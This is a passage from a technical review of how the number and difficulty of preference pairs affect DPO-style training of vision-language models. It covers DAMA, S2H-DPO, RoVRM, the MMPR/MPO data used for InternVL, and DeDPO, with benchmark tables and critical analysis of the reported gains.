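| Pairs used for plain DPO | CLIP's ranking, AMBER | CLIP's ranking, Object HalBench | LLaVA's ranking, AMBER | LLaVA's ranking, Object HalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest quarter | 37.6% | 41.3% | 35.4% | 46.7% |
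| Second quarter | 37.5% | 43.0% | 32.3% | 42.3% |
| Third quarter | 37.9% | 51.0% | 30.5% | 48.3% |
| Easiest quarter | 38.9% | 52.7% | 32.4% | 46.3% |

Several quarters did as well as the full set, which scored 35.7% and 43.3%. With CLIP's ranking, the easiest quarter hardly reduced hallucination on Object HalBench, while the hardest did slightly better than all 180,000 pairs. The choice of quarter mattered much less with LLaVA's ranking. The best quarter changes with the ranking and the test, so the results are more mixed than Qiu and colleagues suggest. They conclude that the second quarter works best and that the hardest contains too many noisy pairs, such as those in which the rejected answer is correct.

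DA-DPO ranks pairs by the signed gap, so the hardest pairs are those where the scorer rates the rejected answer higher. A larger CLIP model disagreed with BPO's labels on 23% of the pairs. If the CLIP model used for the ranking disagrees about as often, nearly all of its hardest quarter consists of pairs where it disagrees with the label. Yet training on that quarter worked well, so CLIP was probably wrong about many of those pairs. The quarters may also contain different kinds of question, because CLIP is much better at judging captions than ordinary questions, and this could explain some of the differences between them.

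### DAMA: adjusting β for each batch

*DAMA* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to 22,000 pairs from RLAIF-V. A language model splits both answers in each pair into short statements, and CLIP compares each statement with the image. The method raises $\beta$ for pairs in which the chosen answer matches the image much better than the rejected one.

DAMA turns the CLIP scores of all the statements in a pair of answers into shares that add up to one. It measures difficulty by subtracting the rejected answer's total share from the chosen answer's, so the result depends partly on how many statements each answer contains. If every statement matches the image equally well, and the chosen answer has six statements and the rejected one four, the difference is 0.2, even though neither answer is more accurate.

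A second adjustment sets $\beta$ for a whole batch, regardless of how difficult each pair is. It compares the batch's average margin with a running average and raises $\beta$ if the model separates its answers unusually well. It also leaves out the 4 pairs with the most extreme margins in each batch of 16.

| Training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Object HalBench, captions with a hallucinated object |
|---|---|
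| None | 52.2% |
| Plain DPO | 21.7% |
| Adjusting β for each pair | 17.5% |
| Adjusting β for each batch | 12.0% |
| Both (DAMA) | 9.1% |

Adjusting for the whole batch helped more than adjusting for single pairs, so most of DAMA's gain doesn't depend on knowing which pairs are hard. Leaving out the extreme pairs contributed little, since the rate was already 13.3% without that step. DAMA gets more from the same data, but Lu and colleagues did not test smaller subsets of the 22,000 pairs, so we don't know how many it needs.

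With DAMA, the share of captions containing a hallucination fell by 83%, or by 58% compared with plain DPO. The abstract gives the reduction in hallucinated responses as 90.0%, but that figure is roughly the share of captions without a hallucination after training. DAMA also lowered the MMHal-Bench hallucination rate from 57% under plain DPO to 41%, and raised the LLaVA-Bench score from 64.6 to 68.0. The improvements over plain DPO were smaller for the 13B model.

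### Selecting a tenth of a text-only dataset

The most ambitious claim about selection comes from work on text-only models. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) uses a preference-trained language model to compute the DPO margin of every pair, then trains a different model on the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins. Across four datasets, with both DPO and reward model training, this gave better results than training on the full set in more than two thirds of the comparisons. The best share to keep was between 10% and 15%.

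Their explanation is that a pair with a margin near zero has a larger gradient than one the model already separates well. That is true for the model that selects the pairs, but in the model trained on them, all pairs start with the same weight, whether the selector found them hard or easy. The selected pairs might still stay informative for longer if both models find the same pairs difficult.

As in DA-DPO, the ranking uses signed margins, so the first pairs are those with strongly negative margins, where the selector scores the rejected response well above the chosen one. Qi and colleagues call such margins undesirable but do not remove the pairs. If many labels in a dataset are wrong, the method could concentrate the errors in the tenth of the data it keeps.

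### When hard pairs help and when clear ones do

Other evidence favours pairs in which one answer is clearly better. Li, Xie and colleagues got some improvement from just 1,400 pairs of best and worst answers, and CLIP-DPO kept only pairs with a wide gap in score. These choices seem to contradict DA-DPO and Qi and colleagues, but label noise can explain both results.

Suppose a label is right with probability $p$, and the model's margin in favour of the truly better answer is $m$. A correct label pushes the model the right way with weight $\sigma(-m)$. A wrong one pushes it the other way with weight $\sigma(m)$. The average push in the right direction is therefore

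$$p\,\sigma(-m)-(1-p)\,\sigma(m)=p-\sigma(m)$$

At the start, the margin $m$ is zero for every pair. A clear pair with a 98% chance of a correct label then has an average push of 0.48, compared with 0.10 for a close pair with a 60% chance, so clear pairs are much more useful at this stage. Once the model has learned the clear pair and its margin reaches 3, its average push falls to 0.03, while a moderately hard pair with 85% label accuracy and a margin of 0.2 still has a push of 0.30. If the close pair's margin has reached 0.5, its average push is −0.02, so further training on it does slight harm.

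By this calculation, clear pairs are better for a short run and moderately hard ones for a longer run. The hardest pairs are useful only if their labels are reliable. The calculation leaves out how much the two answers differ, which also affects the size of an update. It also treats label errors as random.

Hard pairs tend to have noisy labels when a judge ranks sampled answers, because the judge is more likely to get the order wrong when the answers are similar in quality. When an editor instead changes one fact in a correct answer, as in VaPR, the two answers can be almost identical and the label still accurate. Developers can therefore look for similar answers in edited pairs, but should drop ranked pairs whose answers are close in quality.

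### S2H-DPO: harder questions about several images

Difficulty can also come from the question. In *S2H-DPO*, Shukla, Jandial and Ross (2026) built 20,000 pairs at each of three levels, using questions about several images. At level 1, the question names the image to look at. At level 2, the model has to compare or combine named images, for example to decide whether two people are related or to add up shapes. At level 3, the model has to find the right image first, for example when asked to caption the one with a peacock.

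In each level 3 pair, the chosen answer is Qwen2.5-VL-32B's caption of the target image, and the rejected answer is the same model's response to a general request to caption all the images. If the two answers are too similar, the rejected one may have described the right image, so Shukla and colleagues drop the quarter of pairs whose answers are most similar. They want hard questions, but with a clear difference between the answers.

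S2H stands for "simple to hard", but training in that order worked badly. The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's average accuracy on three multi-image tests (BLINK, MANTIS and NLVR2).

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 43.7% |
| Level 2 only | 48.1% |
| Level 1, then level 2 | 44.8% |
| Level 3 only | 47.3% |
| Level 1, then level 3 | 44.2% |
| Levels 2 and 3 mixed | 46.5% |
| Level 1, then levels 2 and 3 mixed | 45.6% |
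| Level 1, then 2, then 3 | 45.6% |
| All three levels mixed | 49.0% |

Starting with level 1 lowered the result every time. Shukla and colleagues suggest that the model learns to rely on the image number in the question and then does poorly when it has to search. Training in several stages also means more updates, which could account for part of the drop.

The 20,000 level 2 pairs alone produced 84% of the gain from all 60,000. Combining levels 2 and 3 gave a lower score than either level alone, while combining all three gave the highest score. These differences are too irregular to show that the extra 40,000 pairs matter much.

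Shukla and colleagues also varied the number of unrelated images in the level 3 pairs from two to five, keeping the set at 20,000. Accuracy peaked at three and fell with more, which they interpret as a trade-off between variety and noise. The trained model was still not very good at the search task itself. On 500 questions with three to five images each, it picked the right image 31% of the time, compared with 24% for the untrained model. Guessing would be right about 26% of the time if questions with three, four and five images were equally common.

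SFT on the chosen answers raised the average across the three tests to 46.9%, so imitating those answers accounts for about 60% of the gain from DPO. The POPE score hardly changed (85.9 before and 85.7 after), so training on the pairs improved the model's handling of several images but did not reduce object hallucination.

### RoVRM: text preferences first

Text preference data is much easier to find than visual preference data. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *RoVRM*, used it to train a reward model for VLMs in three phases:

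1. The reward model trains on text-only comparisons from UltraFeedback, a large public dataset.
2. It trains on visual preference data with a written caption in place of each image.
3. It trains on visual preference pairs with the images themselves.

For the first two phases, the method selects examples whose gradients are close to those of the data in the next phase. About 20,000 text examples worked better than 40,000. Selection mattered most when the reward model was used for reinforcement learning. LLaVA-1.5-7B's AMBER hallucination rate was 23.4% with selected data and 32.2% with all the data. A reward model trained without any text preferences gave 29.1%, which was better than using all the text data.

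Wang and colleagues then trained the reward model with 0, 1,000, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000 visual pairs. They tested it in reinforcement learning and in best-of-8 sampling, where the VLM writes eight answers and the reward model picks one. They plotted the results without listing the values. With no visual pairs, the results were poor, especially in reinforcement learning, but they improved quickly with the first few thousand. Training with the text phases and 5,000 visual pairs worked about as well as training with 83,000 visual pairs and no text phases.

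That is a large saving in visual labels, but the comparison doesn't include a reward model trained on the same 5,000 pairs without the text data. Such a model might have done nearly as well, since Li, Wen and colleagues lost little by training theirs on a small part of VLFeedback. An ablation in best-of-8 sampling is better evidence that the text data helped. Removing the text phase lowered the LLaVA-Bench score from 82.0 to 71.3, while removing the caption phase lowered it only to 78.0.

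The same three phases work with DPO, where the VLM itself trains on each dataset in turn. The last column shows how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those of the untrained 13B model, excluding ties.

| Model and training | AMBER, descriptions with a hallucination | AMBER, coverage | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Instruct win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 37.1% | 50.3% | 66.7 | 46.2% |
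| with DPO | 22.2% | 49.6% | 80.9 | 56.1% |
| with text preferences, then DPO | 17.6% | 50.7% | 83.7 | 73.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 37.2% | 50.6% | 75.6 | 50.0% |
| with DPO | 15.7% | 49.2% | 84.2 | 65.6% |
| with text preferences, then DPO | 12.8% | 49.8% | 86.4 | 78.7% |

The largest gains are in the win rate, which makes sense if text preferences mainly teach a model to give helpful answers. Hallucination also fell by 3 to 5 points more than with DPO alone, without a loss of coverage. Wang and colleagues varied the number of visual pairs only for the reward model, so it is unknown whether text preferences would let DPO work with 5,000 visual pairs too.

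## Hundreds of thousands to millions of pairs: MMPR and the InternVL models

Answer keys make it possible to label millions of reasoning examples. A VLM attempts the same mathematics problem many times, and any correct solution can be paired with any incorrect one. In *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used this method to build most of MMPR, a set of about 3 million pairs. They used MMPR to train InternVL2, a family of open VLMs from Shanghai AI Laboratory.

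Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to improve reasoning rather than reduce hallucination. On MathVista, InternVL2-8B scored 58.3 when it answered directly but only 56.8 when it reasoned step by step. They attribute the drop to SFT, which trains the model only to continue correct text. In use, the model has to continue its own text, including any errors, and a longer solution gives it more chances to make them.

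### Pairs from an answer key

For each question, InternVL2 writes up to 32 solutions, each ending with a final answer in a fixed format. Solutions that match the answer key can be used as chosen answers, and those that are wrong or never reach a clear answer can be used as rejected ones. The method produced about 2.5 million pairs from existing datasets on science, charts, mathematics and text in images. Because it keeps at most 15 pairs per question, these could come from as few as 167,000 questions.

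A question yields a pair only if the model gets it right at least once and wrong at least once, so more attempts make a pair more likely. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one correct solution is about a third with eight attempts and 81% with 32.

Wang and colleagues left general questions about photographs out of this part of the set. The reference answer to such a question is often a single word, so a program comparing responses with it would reject a correct synonym or a full sentence.

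The program checks only the final answer, not the reasoning. Suppose a model knows the answer to a four-option question 40% of the time and guesses otherwise. It will be right 55% of the time, and 27% of its correct solutions will be lucky guesses. DPO then makes the reasoning in those solutions more probable too.

The answer key can be doubtful. One published question is why somebody might own a teddy bear with a ribbon, coloured pencils and a patterned blanket. The keyed answer is that the bear was a gift and the owner is a fan of art, but another option, that the owner is a child who likes to play and draw, seems at least as likely.

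### Questions without an answer key

The other 750,000 or so pairs come from DropoutNTP (dropout next-token prediction). The chosen answer is one InternVL2 wrote with access to the image. To get the rejected answer, Wang and colleagues cut the chosen one in half and have InternVL2-8B write a new ending without the image. BDHS does much the same, but with most of the image hidden.

No judge checks either answer. In one published pair, both answers place a woman in a public park, but the rejected one gives vaguer reasons.

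To test DropoutNTP, Wang and colleagues trained InternVL2-8B on RLAIF-V's questions and chosen answers and changed only the rejected answers.

| Source of the rejected answers | Object HalBench, captions with a hallucinated object | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 18.4% | 40.6% |
| POVID | 10.5% | 38.5% |
| STIC | 9.4% | 37.5% |
| SeVa | 9.1% | 39.6% |
| RLAIF-V | 7.3% | 32.3% |
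| DropoutNTP | 7.6% | 31.3% |

DropoutNTP and RLAIF-V are effectively tied, since the gap on MMHal-Bench is a single answer. DropoutNTP also needed 42% fewer tokens per pair than RLAIF-V's claim-by-claim checks. The result suggests that rejected answers don't need a judge, but it doesn't show this for chosen answers, because the ones in this test had already passed RLAIF-V's checks.

Wang and colleagues suggest that DropoutNTP beat SeVa and STIC because VLMs are rarely trained on damaged images and describe them unusually badly. VLMs are trained on plain text, so their answers without an image are more natural and make harder negatives. The length of the shared opening also matters. Keeping a quarter of the original answer raised the hallucination rate on Object HalBench to 9.3%, and keeping three quarters raised it to 11.6%.

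### What mixed preference optimisation adds to DPO

After plain DPO on large preference sets, the model sometimes repeated itself or gave poor explanations. Mixed preference optimisation (MPO) therefore adds a quality loss $\mathcal{L}_q$ and an SFT loss $\mathcal{L}_g$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}}=0.8\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+0.2\,\mathcal{L}_q+\mathcal{L}_g$$

$$\mathcal{L}_q=-\log\sigma\big(\beta h(y_w)-\delta\big)-\log\sigma\big(\delta-\beta h(y_l)\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_g=-\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

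Here $h$ is the log-ratio from the DPO loss, $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the chosen answer, and $\delta$ is a moving average of earlier rewards $\beta h$. The quality loss comes from a method called BCO and scores each answer separately as good or bad.

Plain DPO gives the same loss to a pair with log-ratios of −5 for the chosen answer and −10 for the rejected one as to a pair with +2 and −3. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\delta=0$, the quality loss is 1.29 for the first pair and 1.15 for the second, so it favours a more probable chosen answer. But $\delta$ moves with the rewards, and once it reaches −0.75, the first pair's quality loss also falls to 1.15. The SFT loss has no moving baseline, so it keeps pushing the chosen answer's probability up.

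Wang and colleagues compared the losses on M3CoT, a set of science, mathematics and common-sense questions with images. They made the preference pairs from its training questions.

| Training of InternVL2-8B | Accuracy, direct answers | Accuracy, step by step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 57.0% |
| SFT on correct solutions | 65.7% | 68.5% |
| DPO | 75.8% | 72.7% |
| DPO and SFT loss | 76.4% | 78.9% |
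| Quality loss alone | 78.1% | 78.4% |
| DPO and quality loss | 77.5% | 78.5% |
| All three (MPO) | 77.7% | 79.1% |

Plain DPO did much better than SFT, but the resulting model was worse at reasoning step by step than at answering directly. Adding the SFT loss fixed this. Wang and colleagues call the SFT loss a key component, yet the quality loss alone scored within a point of MPO. This could matter for collecting data, because the quality loss needs only a judgement of each answer rather than a matched pair.

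Much of plain DPO's problem was that no final answer could be extracted from 16.4% of its responses, compared with 0.4% for DPO with the SFT loss and 0.3% for MPO. If those figures come from the same test, about 87% of the plain DPO model's extractable answers were correct, though it may have failed to give an answer mostly on hard questions.

### Gains in reasoning

The full MMPR set improved both sizes of InternVL2 that Wang and colleagues trained.

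| Test | 8B before | 8B after MPO | 76B before | 76B after MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3CoT | 59.3 | 79.2 | 65.4 | 82.0 |
| MathVista | 58.3 | 67.0 | 67.5 | 70.9 |
| MathVision (competition mathematics) | 20.4 | 25.7 | 23.7 | 30.6 |
| MMMU | 51.2 | 54.0 | 58.3 | 64.4 |
| MM-Vet | 54.2 | 56.2 | 65.7 | 69.5 |
| MMHal-Bench score | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 4.2 |

The 20-point gain on M3CoT is a poor measure of how much reasoning improved in general, because MMPR includes pairs made from M3CoT questions. The gains on MathVision and MMMU are more typical.

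SFT on MMPR's chosen answers raised the 8B model's step-by-step MathVista score from 56.8 to 64.2, and MPO raised it to 67.0. Imitating correct solutions accounts for almost three quarters of MPO's gain on MathVista and about half on M3CoT. The rejected solutions clearly help, but less than the overall gains suggest.

MPO barely changed the model's score on POPE, a test of object hallucination, when the model answered directly (86.9 before, 87.0 after). With step-by-step reasoning, the score rose from 82.9 to 88.1. Most of that gain made up for the points that reasoning had lost on these simple yes/no questions before MPO.

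### More pairs from the same 7,861 questions

Wang and colleagues also trained on 10,000, 40,000, 70,000 and 100,000 pairs from M3CoT. Accuracy rose each time, and with 100,000 pairs it reached 76.4% for direct answers and 78.9% for step-by-step answers. They conclude that scaling up reasoning data is important.

All four sets, however, came from the same 7,861 training questions. The smallest set has about 1.3 pairs per question and the largest about 13, so the larger sets added more solutions to the same questions, whereas larger sets in VaPR added new questions. Training length probably grew too. If these runs used the main run's batch size of 256 and single pass, 10,000 pairs would give only 39 updates, and 100,000 would give 391. Ten passes over the smallest set would have been a useful control for training length.

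The gains from adding pairs may also level off. Training on the 100,000 M3CoT pairs gave a step-by-step score of 78.9 on M3CoT, and training on the full MMPR set, with over 30 times as many pairs, gave 79.2. The extra pairs added only 0.3 points on this test, though most of them cover other subjects and may have helped there.

### From 3 million pairs to 200,000

The next models in the series used far fewer pairs. *InternVL3* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used about 300,000 for MPO. The 8B, 38B and 78B models generated the solutions after SFT, and every model size trained on the same set. *InternVL3.5* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used about 200,000 pairs and followed MPO with online reinforcement learning. The table gives averages over seven tests of reasoning and mathematics.

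| Model | After SFT | After MPO | After online reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-1B | 24.6 | 25.1 | – |
| InternVL3-8B | 41.4 | 44.3 | – |
| InternVL3-38B | 48.3 | 52.8 | – |
| InternVL3-78B | 50.5 | 54.6 | – |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 25.7 | 29.1 | 33.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 53.6 | 56.3 | 60.3 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 57.7 | 61.4 | 66.0 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 60.4 | 62.4 | 66.9 |

Small models can evidently learn from off-policy solutions, which other models have written. InternVL3.5-1B gained 3.4 points from solutions it probably hadn't written, since Wang, Gao and colleagues reused existing ones to avoid sampling new ones. InternVL3-1B gained only half a point, though, perhaps because much larger models had written its training solutions.

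On the six tests that both papers report, MPO raised InternVL2-8B's scores by an average of 6.0 points with 3 million pairs and InternVL3.5-8B's by 2.7 with 200,000. The newer model had less to learn from the pairs because its SFT data already included long, filtered reasoning examples. Neither the InternVL3 paper nor the InternVL3.5 paper compares different numbers of pairs on the same model, so these results don't establish that 200,000 pairs work as well as 3 million. They do show that a few hundred thousand pairs can improve a strong VLM's reasoning by 2 to 4 points.

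### Pairs or online reinforcement learning

Online reinforcement learning uses the same labels as MMPR's main method, but the model keeps writing new solutions as it trains. InternVL3.5 uses a version called GSPO. For each question, the model writes a group of $G$ solutions with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and each solution's advantage is

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

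Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If two of eight solutions are correct and get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0, each correct solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

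Wang, Gao and colleagues excluded the easiest and hardest MMPR questions by keeping only those for which 20% to 80% of the existing solutions were correct. Adding some newer datasets brought the total to about 70,000 questions. They then compared the methods on InternVL3.5-8B.

| Training after SFT | GPU-hours | Average of seven reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.6 |
| MPO | about 300 | 56.3 |
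| GSPO, one pass | about 5,500 | 57.3 |
| GSPO, two passes | about 11,000 | 58.2 |
| MPO, then one pass of GSPO | about 5,800 | 60.3 |

MPO achieved almost three quarters of the gain from one pass of GSPO in about 5% of the computing time. The real difference in computing time is smaller, because MPO's 300 hours probably don't include generating the solutions, whereas GSPO generates new ones throughout training.

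Training with MPO and then GSPO also scored 2 points higher than two passes of GSPO, with about half the compute. Wang, Gao and colleagues explain that a better model generates better solutions for GSPO to learn from. The combination had the highest average score, but results on individual tests were less consistent. For example, MPO alone lowered the MathVerse score from 55.8 to 54.8.

So training on a fixed set of pairs is a good first step for reasoning because it takes relatively little compute, but online training improves reasoning more. The comparison may not hold for hallucination in long descriptions, which have no answer key.

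### Reusing the pairs in AMALIA-VL

In *AMALIA-VL*, Glória-Silva, Cardeira and colleagues (2026) included 100,000 pairs from InternVL3.5's MPO data when they trained an open VLM for European Portuguese. They excluded material with restrictive licences.

A further 100,000 pairs came mainly from AMALIA-VL's own answers. Gemma4-31B, an open Google model, made small edits to improve some of these answers, and an open Qwen model scored 32 candidates per question. Glória-Silva and colleagues used a different model for scoring to avoid bias towards Gemma's own edits. They had also tried open reward models, but these gave inconsistent scores for Portuguese. Safety examples brought the total to about 300,000.

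DPO on this mixture raised the average across 18 benchmarks only from 54.5 to 55.1. The clearest gains were in reading text, with OCRBench rising from 59.0 to 62.4. Reasoning results were mixed, with MathVision rising from 12.2 to 14.0 and MMStar falling from 44.7 to 44.0. POPE barely changed, from 89.3 to 89.1. No run excluded the InternVL pairs, so their contribution could be anything from a small benefit to a small loss. The model's developers attributed its weakness in mathematics to a lack of long reasoning examples in Portuguese.

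### Where more pairs stopped helping

The clearest signs that adding preference pairs eventually stops helping come from other kinds of model. Olmo 3, a text-only language model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved on two tasks with more pairs, but only up to about 75,000 to 100,000. The best number differed by task, so a single target for the whole dataset can be too high for some abilities and too low for others.

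*DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 on pairs of images. People had labelled a quarter of the pairs, and the open VLM Qwen2.5-VL-7B labelled the rest. The score is PickScore, an automatic estimate of which images people prefer.

| Pairs | Plain DPO | DeDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21.71 | 21.91 |
| 10,000 | 21.76 | 21.86 |
| 20,000 | 21.79 | 21.87 |
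| 50,000 | 21.76 | 21.85 |
| 100,000 | 21.70 | 21.87 |

Plain DPO gained almost nothing from 20 times as many pairs. Pham and colleagues' standard run for this model has 1,000 updates. If they kept to that here, every model trained for equally long, and the comparison separates the effect of new pairs from that of extra updates, which most size comparisons for VLMs can't do. The quality of the pairs may have changed, though. The 5,000 pairs were filtered from a larger public set, and Pham and colleagues suspect that going beyond them brought in noisier preferences.

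They also kept the number of human labels at about 1,200 and added only machine-labelled pairs. Plain DPO peaked at 21.82 with 8,000 added pairs and fell to 21.69 with 98,000. Qwen agreed with people on about 80% of pairs, so with 98,000 added pairs, wrong machine labels would outnumber human labels by about 16 to 1.

DeDPO uses the human labels to estimate and correct the machine's errors. If $\ell(z)$ is the DPO loss on a pair with the human label $z$, and $\ell(\hat z)$ the loss with the machine label, the total is

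$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{all pairs}}\big[\ell(\hat z)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{human-labelled}}\big[\ell(z)-\ell(\hat z)\big]$$

The second term cancels the average effect of wrong machine labels if the human-labelled pairs are a random sample. This stopped the decline, but DeDPO did no better with 100,000 pairs than with 5,000. Label noise therefore can't be the only reason the extra pairs didn't help. The model may have learned what it could from the first few thousand pairs, at least within 1,000 updates.

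In a 2026 study of Janus-Pro, a DeepSeek model that both interprets and generates images, DPO with 150 to 288 pairs did not improve image generation. That range is too narrow to rule out a benefit from thousands of pairs.
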